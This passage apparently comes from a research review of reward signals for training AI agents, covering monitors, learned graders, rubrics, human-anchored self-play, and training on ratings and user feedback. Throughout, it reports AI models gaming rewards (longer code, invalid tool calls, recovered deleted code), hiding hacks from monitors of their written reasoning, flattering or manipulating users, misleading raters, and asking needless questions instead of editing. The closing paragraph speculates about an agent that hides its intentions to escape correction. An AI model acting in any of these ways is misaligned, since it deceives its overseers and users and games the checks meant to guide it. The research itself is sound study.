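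The same monitor imposed the penalties and counted the shortcuts, which weakens this result. If the model had learned a shortcut that was not on the list, passes that used it would count as clean. Reading a random sample of the clean passes could test for this.

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts without giving them up. Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed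 roughly constant.

The Qwen Team's monitor avoids this problem because it checks agents' actions for evidence. Fu's evidence that agents guess at their tests also comes from their written reasoning. If a developer penalised such remarks, the agents might stop writing down their guesses but continue to make them.

### Graders that learn from test results

A trained model can grade code without running any tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) built a 30-billion-parameter model that reads a complete rollout and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether it solved the problem. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it ranges from 0 to 1. This score can distinguish between two failed attempts when one came much closer to solving the problem.

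Using this grader to select among up to 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for one coding model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one. Adding the grader to reinforcement learning improved the result by 3 points over training on tests alone.

A grader that is good at picking the best attempt may still be bad for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a grader that were almost equally useful for selection, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, one supported steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The version that worked for training scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the other, and its scores were closer to the real chances of success.

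The difference matters because selection uses only the top score, while training uses all of them. Suppose two correct attempts score 0.9 and 0.3, and two wrong ones score 0.6 each. Selection picks a correct attempt. But the group-relative rule compares each score with the mean, which is 0.6, so training encourages the first correct attempt, discourages the second equally, and neither encourages nor discourages the two wrong ones.

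Shum and colleagues labelled this kind of grader's training examples by whether the tests passed, so it learned to predict test results rather than apply a new standard. A grader trained on maintainers' decisions might capture more of what tests leave out, but it would need many more reviews than METR's 296. Shum and colleagues' graders generally needed more than 20,000 examples to keep making better choices as the number of attempts grew, and those with fewer than 5,000 sometimes made worse ones.

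### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric can include qualities that automatic graders leave out. *CodeMidas* (2026) mentions Agentic Rubrics, a system that scores patches against criteria based on the codebase, without running tests. The Qwen Team used rubrics for web pages, which can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click. Each of 671 tasks had a checklist of about 26 items. More than a third of the items concerned whether the page worked, and the rest covered things such as content, layout and ease of use.

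Models scored pages made by eight AI systems. Their rankings of the systems were close to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.81 for one scoring model and 0.905 for another. But the scoring models agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons, and the one with the better overall ranking agreed less often. Random guessing would agree with people half the time if every comparison had a winner, so ties probably explain part of the disagreement. Errors on single pages can cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks, but reinforcement learning updates the policy on single pages, so agreement on individual comparisons is more relevant to training.

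Agents can also game a rubric. When the grader judged pages from screenshots and source code, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. In response, the team used a grader that interacts with the page. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, a program carries them out in a browser, and a judge model scores the recording and the code against the rubric. With this grader, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

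The team also used the interactive grader to pick the best of four pages for each task and trained a model on its choices. In a human evaluation, the model's score rose from 78 to 84. This is stronger evidence of improvement than a rise in the grader's scores, which could have come from the model gaming the grader.

To grade whole programs written from a specification, the Qwen Team had a model write its own checklist and inspect each program. The team measured how often the model picked the best of up to four attempts, as judged by the original project's tests. The model made basic mistakes. It often read the code without running it, sometimes fixed a program's bugs before grading it, and explained away failed tests.

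The team rewrote the instructions to prevent each fault, and the grader's accuracy rose from 58% in the first revised version to 67% in the fourth. It fell to 60% in a fifth version with long lists of prohibitions. People had improved the grader by studying its mistakes, but they still measured its accuracy against a test suite, which cannot show whether a grader gives readability proper weight.

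### Reward programs written by a model

In robotics, a reward is often a short program that adds up points for things like moving closer to a target. People normally write and adjust it by trial and error. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a model that can interpret video to write and adjust the reward.

The process starts from a written instruction, which in one case told a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The model splits the instruction into steps and writes several candidate reward programs. The system trains a policy on each program, and the model then evaluates the robot's behavior, scoring each step and noting what went wrong. It keeps the best candidate, revises the list of steps and the reward program, and starts again.

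An earlier system, Eureka, also had a model write reward programs, but it revised them using only figures such as success rates. The robot was told to push a package to a goal. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package there instead, which counted as a success. A reward written by people did not produce the intended push either, but the robot trained by the new method did push the package.

Across 16 tasks, Lee and colleagues report success rates comparable to those of the other methods, though lower than Eureka's on some tasks. They also report behaviour that followed the instructions much more closely. A vision model also judged how closely the behaviour followed the instructions, so that result may partly reflect preferences it shares with the model inside the loop.

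The new method corrected the throwing without extra guidance from people, by checking the robot's behaviour against the whole instruction. That instruction already required contact with the package, which a success rate doesn't measure. A software request may leave much more unstated, since the person making it may assume that any competent programmer would write documentation.

### Writing the criteria and auditing the grader

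Some checks need very little human time. Once someone decides that a web page should respond to a click, a program can test the click on every version the agent produces. Programs can check formatting rules and many of a user's written requirements in the same way.

Much of what tests leave out is written down elsewhere. Large projects have style guides, documentation rules and years of review comments, and a model could turn these into a rubric. A person still has to write the criteria when nobody has recorded the standard or when two standards conflict. For example, a maintainer may have to decide how much speed to give up for code that is easier to change, and that one decision can be used to grade many thousands of rollouts.

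Auditing is harder to automate, because people can't tell from a grader's own figures what it misses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to use automatic tools to look for cheating in the records of agents' runs. In NIST's own search, people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST improved its tool during the search, but warned that the tool could still have missed some cases.

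To find missed cases, somebody has to read runs that the tool marked clean, but not very many of them. If 5% of those runs contain a fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. For a fault in 0.5% of runs, the sample has to be about 600. A second model could do some of this reading, as one does in the Qwen Team's training loop, though it should preferably be unrelated to the grader. The audit also has to be repeated during training because a policy can learn new shortcuts between audits.

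## Human behaviour as an anchor for self-play

Recordings of human behaviour can also guide an agent, without anyone having to score its attempts. A human anchor is a penalty that keeps a policy close to this recorded behaviour. Researchers have studied it mainly in games and simulated driving, where agents practise with copies of themselves but must later deal with people.

### Conventions that only the copies share

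*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Swerving works only if both robots follow the same rule. Self-play rewards an agent for following the same rule as its copies, whether or not people follow that rule.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) tested self-play in a simulated traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well in their own group but badly when placed in a group with the opposite convention.

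Lerer and Peysakhovich then added 20 observations of the group a new agent would join, two for each driver. These were enough to guide training to the group's convention, but far too few to teach driving by imitation alone.

Go doesn't have this problem because it is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An optimal strategy for a balanced game of this kind never loses on average against any opponent, including an unfamiliar one. This guarantee doesn't hold when players have to cooperate, even with unlimited computing power.

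### The anchored objective

To build an anchor, developers first train a model to predict what people do in each situation. The policy then maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ human model)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty of the same form, but measured the distance from an earlier version of the policy, which told it nothing new about people.

For a single decision with fixed scores, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

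human probability × exp(score ÷ λ)

Suppose a car at a junction can wait or go. People wait 90% of the time. Going scores 1.0, and waiting scores 0.8 because it takes longer.

| Weight λ | Probability of going | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.82 |
| Very large | 10% | 0.82 |

If both actions scored the same, the policy would match the human frequencies at any weight above zero. This may explain why an anchor with a small weight can determine which convention the copies adopt. Early in self-play, when they still move almost at random, neither side of the road is much better than the other, so even a small pull towards human behaviour can decide which side they choose.

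An anchor can even raise an agent's score. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) anchored search to human play when choosing moves in the board game Diplomacy. With an anchor weight of 0.001, the search scored about 5% higher against six human-imitating agents than unanchored search did, and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. At a weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much as that model.

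### From DORA to Diplodocus

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. In the version these researchers used, players cannot talk. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so allies need shared habits about who attacks and who supports.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human data. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78% against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. DORA still did not play optimally, since an agent trained to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

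In the seven-player game, equally good players would each score 14.3% on average. A single DORA averaged 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, while a single SearchBot averaged only 1.1% against six DORAs. Two versions of DORA from separate training runs also did badly when one played against copies of the other, averaging 7.5% and 3.2%. DORA had learned conventions that worked only with copies from the same training run.

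A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a human anchor to self-play. They tested two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Each of four agents played 50 games:

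| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against a model of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much clearer.

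Starting from human play was not enough without an anchor during self-play. Another agent first learned to imitate people and then trained by self-play without one. Its play became less human-like during training, and it averaged 15% in a mixed group of AI agents, compared with 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

### Thirty minutes of driving

Driving researchers had already used anchors. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) added a small penalty for departing from human driving, and *SPACeR* (2025) anchored self-play to a large model of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues measured how much human data such an anchor needs.

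They used nine-second traffic scenes from a public dataset collected by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They trained each anchor only on the path of the Waymo vehicle, which an expert drove manually. Two hundred scenes, 0.04% of the 500,000 available for training, gave 30 minutes of driving.

The policy then learned from scratch by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The anchor had a weight of 0.075. Training used 20 billion simulated transitions of a tenth of a second each, about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

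To test coordination, the researchers had the policy control one car in each of 10,000 new scenes, while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the car was driving towards it.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
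| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data did not clearly reduce them further. With only ten minutes, total collisions were higher than without an anchor. Even with 30 minutes, the share of trips that ended safely hardly changed, because the policy left the road more often. SMART, a model trained mainly by imitation on the full dataset, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% and reached its goal safely in only 65.4% of scenes.

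At-fault collisions were also milder with an anchor. Only 2.0% of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without one. Anchored cars kept larger gaps and gave way more often, but they took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a trip, compared with 3.8 seconds without an anchor. Some of the gain may therefore come from driving more slowly, not from following human conventions. An unanchored policy with a reward for moderate speed would be a useful comparison.

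The anchor still reduced at-fault collisions in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, from 4.9% to 2.6%. When the other cars in these scenes followed a simple program that adjusts to the vehicle ahead, the reduction was smaller, from 3.8% to 2.8%.

No human driver took part in any of these tests. Recorded cars cannot brake or swerve in response to the car the policy controls, and may hit it from behind. The rule-based cars do react, but not as people would. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

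Self-play also used human input beyond the 30 minutes, taking its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same 30-minute anchor, increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut at-fault collisions from 14% to 0.7%. The variety of scenes therefore made a much larger difference than the anchor did.

People can instead write the conventions into the reward. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, an earlier self-play system called GIGAFLOW used nine individually tuned reward terms to produce natural driving. Building on its ideas, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies without human driving data on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. However, they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines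 and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Practising only with cooperative copies of themselves could easily encourage that reliance.

### Why a little data can settle a convention

By itself, the imitation model trained on 30 minutes of driving data reached its goal safely in only 37% of the replayed scenes, compared with 97% for the policy that used it as an anchor. The policy learned to drive competently through self-play, and the recordings guided it towards the competent way of driving that was closest to people's.

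Choosing among workable conventions can take little information. In another experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich, a speaker had 20 symbols for telling a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, but 13 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them. This works only if the group already has a stable convention, as Lerer and Peysakhovich assume.

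Some methods need no human data because they choose behaviour that does not depend on an arbitrary convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes one such method for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In preliminary tests, agents trained this way scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-play agents did. For the two robots, such a method might favour slowing down, which is safe with any partner but wastes time. Without human data, it could not discover which side of the road people use.

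Small samples of human play can miss rare conventions. Experienced Hanabi players sometimes give a hint about one card to tell a partner to play a different one. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) tested whether a model would learn this convention by imitating 1,700 human games. The games came from a collection that *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) deliberately kept small to encourage methods that need little data.

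When people played a card after a colour hint about a different one, they failed 61 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information. In the same situation, the imitation model did no better than expected. It had learned the most common convention, playing a card immediately after a colour hint about that card, and failed 60 points less often than expected on those plays. Its partner in the test was an AI agent that seldom uses the rarer convention, which may partly explain the failure. More data might also help, since Fukushima and Puphal found that imitations of an AI player improved steadily with more games.

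### When the missing information is what to do

An anchor affects how an agent acts, but not which tasks it practises. A coding agent trained with a human anchor, but only on puzzles, would solve them in a more human way and still spend all its time on puzzles. In the driving study, the recordings supplied each car's destination and the reward defined a successful trip. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore limit their broader conclusion to cases with "clear metrics for desirable behavior".

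Conventions are also easier to sample because they recur. Nearly every traffic scene shows which side people drive on. Half an hour of recorded programming might show how a team names variables and divides up its changes, but it would show little about which features customers need. Those needs vary between projects and can change from month to month. Recordings also don't show whether the work was worth doing; a team may spend weeks on a feature that nobody uses.

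A small sample can still help agents that write their own tasks, as the pool of 50 reference bugs did in code repair. But people had already decided that the agent should repair bugs, and the sample only showed what realistic bugs look like.

### When the best behaviour is not human

An anchor has a cost when people rarely do the best thing. In the two-action formula, an action that people choose with probability h becomes the policy's more likely choice only if its score advantage exceeds

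λ × ln((1 − h)/h)

With λ at 0.1, the required advantage is 0.22 for an action that people take one time in ten, 0.69 for one time in a thousand and 1.38 for one time in a million. If the human model gives an action zero probability, no advantage is large enough. Jacob and colleagues note that programs trained without human games play chess and Go at a superhuman level, often in ways people find hard to understand. A strong anchor could rule out some of their best moves. It could similarly discourage a coding agent from using an unfamiliar but much faster algorithm.

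Diplodocus reduced this drawback by weighting human behaviour differently for itself and for other players. It predicted their moves with weights of up to 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own with a weight of 0.0001. At that weight, even a one-in-a-million action needs an advantage of only 0.0014. The agent could therefore predict human-like moves from others without having to imitate them closely.

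Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest gradually reducing the anchor's weight to zero during training. Once every copy drives on the right, none gains by switching sides, so the convention should survive without the anchor. Subtler conventions may not survive. The Diplomacy agent that began by imitating people drifted from human play when it trained without an anchor.

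## Human ratings and user feedback as a training signal

Ratings can show whether people were satisfied with a result, which recordings of human behaviour do not. Someone who asked an agent for software can judge whether it does what they had in mind, whether they like using it and whether it was worth building, none of which a test suite measures. But training needs far more scores than people have time to give, so developers usually train a reward model to predict the ratings.

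### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw a score. Contractors watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A reward model then learned to score every step so that the preferred clips had higher totals. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

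exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If it predicted 73% for the first clip, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses that clip and 1.31 when they choose the other, so surprising choices change the model most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

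The reward model then scores each new rollout in place of the raters, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the total score. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward.

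People sometimes gave better guidance than the game's score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random seldom passes another car, so it has little to learn from. Raters favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their ratings outperformed one trained on the score.

The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies went on forever. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and had learned only part of the goal. A program made the comparisons in this experiment using the game's true score, so the result shows that feedback can go out of date but not that people have to update it.

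### What raters notice, and where they disagree

People can spot waste in work that a grader marks correct. *Annotrace* (2026) presents a tool for labelling the individual steps of an agent's run, and describes a run that reached the right answer after eight wasted search cycles. Step-by-step labelling has also worked on a large scale for simpler tasks. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters marked good and bad moments as agents and people carried out instructions such as putting a tissue roll on a bathtub. They made 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

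Long runs are much harder to label. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had 22 computer science graduate students find the step at which a failed run went wrong. In 310 pairs of labels, each from two students labeling the same run, the students chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. They agreed on which role in the system was responsible in 66.1% of pairs.

One person's ratings can also be inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected ratings from 50 people as they watched agents act, and found that they rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. Christiano and colleagues had asked people for comparisons instead of scores, partly because people find it easier to be consistent when comparing. Averaging many ratings also removes much of the random error, but it doesn't remove a preference that most raters share, such as a liking for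 confident answers, and a policy can learn to exploit that preference.

### Cursor's real-time training

Users react to a product whether or not anyone asks them to rate it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, uses these reactions to train its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its work with users, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is nearly always about the version being trained.

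In a live comparison, the new model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The company reported these results itself, as it did those for Composer 2.5 below. The shorter delay may have prevented some of the dissatisfied messages.

The method addresses two sources of drift. Its tasks come from the product's users, so nobody has to estimate what real work looks like, and the person who needed the result judges it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. But users can reward only what they notice, and they usually respond within an hour of an edit. Even an edit that stays in the code for a week may make the next feature harder to add.

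On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer also learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid tool calls, meaning badly formed requests to read a file or run a command. This worked because Cursor had been discarding examples that contained such calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they undo it, while a question scores 0. The model then gets a higher average score by asking whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. If each question scores −0.3 instead, editing is better once that chance exceeds 35%. Some questions are useful, so a person has to decide how much asking is too much. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model edited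 code, and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder when real users are the judges, because users complain if they don't get what they need. However, both tricks exploited the program that turned users' reactions into rewards, which didn't require fooling a user, so Cursor's engineers had to repair it.

### Feedback on a single message

A user's reaction to a long piece of work gives little indication of which decisions helped or hurt. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a more precise method. When the model makes a mistake in one message, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, like a list of available tools. The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the same model without it. If the hint lowers the probability of the wrong call from 20% to 1%, training on that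 message moves the model's probability without the hint towards 1%. The usual reward still applies to the whole rollout.

This matters because a single bad call among hundreds barely affects the final score. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as for errors. A missing tool is easy to locate because the environment reports it. When an explanation is confusing or a plan is poor, someone first has to decide which message was at fault, and *LongRCA Bench* suggests that careful people will often disagree.

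Cursor also expanded the part of training that involves no users. Composer had begun to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor gave the new version 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous one. For some of these, an agent removes a feature from a real codebase while keeping the rest working, and the model has to rebuild the feature until its tests pass. The tasks resemble ordinary programming, but there is no user to complain if the model takes a shortcut. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library's interface. Cursor found both shortcuts with monitoring agents.

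### Learning from engineers' replies

In another part of *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team measured how useful users' reactions are as a training signal. It analysed records of senior engineers at the company working with a coding assistant. A judge model read each engineer's reply and labelled the assistant's previous response as positive, negative or neutral. A reply such as "No, revert it" is clearly negative. An engineer who rephrases a request has probably rejected the first attempt, and one who moves on to a new requirement has probably accepted the previous response. The judge had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt.

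This produced 535,737 labels from 125,528 conversations. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. More than three quarters of the complaints were about faulty execution or a misunderstood request. The engineers did no extra work to provide these labels.

The team then used a method called Span-KTO, which treats everything the assistant does between two user messages as one span. For each span, r is the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy now makes it than the original model did. Training compares r with z, a running average over spans, and tries to increase

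σ(β(r − z)) for a span the user liked

σ(β(z − r)) for a span the user rejected

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply it responds. Training therefore makes liked responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. Because σ levels off, training has little further effect on a span whose probability has already shifted far in the right direction. The model simply imitates neutral spans.

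On SWE-bench Verified, Span-KTO solved 59.8% of the problems, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all the recorded responses equally. On Aone-bench, the company's internal software benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. Both models learned from the same conversations, so the labels probably account for the difference. The team didn't compare Span-KTO with reinforcement learning on tests, so it's unclear whether users' reactions are a better signal than test results.

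Some of the improvement was in qualities that a pass-or-fail test cannot reward. On problems that the models failed to solve, another model rated Span-KTO's efficiency 34.5% higher and its communication 26.5% higher. An agent that stops making pointless attempts and explains what is blocking it can save a user time even if it fails the test.

Rejected responses were also worth keeping, since a response that annoyed an engineer may still contain many sensible steps. In a simpler method that only changes how strongly the model imitates each response, giving rejected responses a weight of 0.8 raised the average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 44.4%. Ignoring them lowered it to 37.2%.

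The team chose not to train a reward model on these reactions because it expected such a model to reduce users' varied intentions to a fixed proxy, which a stronger policy would learn to exploit. With recorded reactions, the policy has no live scorer to exploit during training, but it also gets no feedback on new kinds of mistakes until people have used the new version.

### Reactions that reward the wrong thing

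A reward model can predict people's reactions accurately and still produce bad results when used for training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened for only about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users.

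Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot with this model alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. The larger weight also caused a bigger drop in the helpfulness score, and safety scores fell at both weights. The chatbot's tone became bubbly, and over-optimisation led it to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users did send more hearts, as predicted, but it was a mistake to treat hearts as a measure of usefulness.

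OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

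Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, automatic evaluations looked good and users in a live test seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. More ratings of the same kind would only have strengthened the case for release. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that qualitative concerns can block a launch.

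An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A random sample of 60 conversations would have about a 30% chance of including none with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on user feedback can teach manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

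### Answers that persuade the rater

Raters who are paid to find the right answer can also make mistakes that training reinforces. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They then asked people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Accuracy hardly improved, but approval did. These are the increases, in percentage points:

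| Task and training reward | Answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 18.3 |

The models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed the few simple tests a rater was likely to try. Checking was hard because a passage was about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), and a person reading 250 words a minute gets through a fifth of that in three minutes.

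Later work casts doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage. The policy was given such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

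Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward hacking did not return. The original policy therefore didn't improve because text was missing, but another change must have helped stop the hacking. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model.

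Their experiment suggests that human feedback works much better when both the grader and the policy have the information they need to be right. Developers can often provide this information, for instance by letting a rater run the program or search the passage. Providing it is harder with ordinary users. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

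### Simulated users who disagree

Developers sometimes put a simulated user in a training environment so the agent can practise asking questions or admitting that it is stuck. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative essay from 2026, suggests that these simulations may teach the wrong lesson, because the many firms that build environments may disagree about when an agent should stop and ask. If one environment rewards a question and another penalises it in a similar situation, the agent can't learn a consistent rule about users, and its most reliable policy may be to keep working on the task whatever happens.

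The group-relative rule would make this worse in an environment with no simulated user. Suppose that seven of the eight rollouts in a group end with an honest report that the task can't be done, and one passes by exploiting a loophole. The rollout that exploits the loophole gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. Developers can add tasks that reward honest reports, but if all of these tasks are short, the agent may learn to report that a task can't be done only early in a run.

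The essay compares this with disagreement among human raters, which may have taught earlier models to give vague answers that nobody strongly disliked. It offers no direct evidence that simulated users are as inconsistent as the argument requires. One could test the idea by training two copies of an agent, one with conflicting simulated users and one with consistent ones, and counting how often each reports an impossible task.

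### Rewards from consequences

In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, proposed a smaller role for human judgement. They want agents to learn mainly from measured consequences, such as costs, error rates, sales or exam results, while users decide which consequences count. If a user asks for help with getting fit, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For a user learning Spanish, it might be an exam result. In its simplest form, the reward would be

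w₁ × first measurement + w₂ × second measurement + …

The user's satisfaction would then adjust the weights. During training, the agent would pursue the current reward while a slower process changed that reward to please the user. Silver and Sutton expect this to let a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of independent learning. For a software agent, the measurements might include crashes, support requests and the time needed to add the next feature.

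A persuasive explanation is less likely to raise a reward based on measured consequences than a human's rating, because it doesn't stop a program from crashing. But some important consequences take months to appear, and others aren't measured. If a user complains about crashes, the system can change the weight it gives them only if it already counts them.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI alignment, objects that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous. A sufficiently capable agent that earns reward for heart rate and steps might force its user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to get signs of satisfaction through pressure or deception. Silver responds to this kind of worry by saying that the system would notice people's distress and change what it pursues. Byrnes replies that an agent good enough at planning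 would expect the correction and avoid it, for example by hiding its intentions until nobody could stop it.

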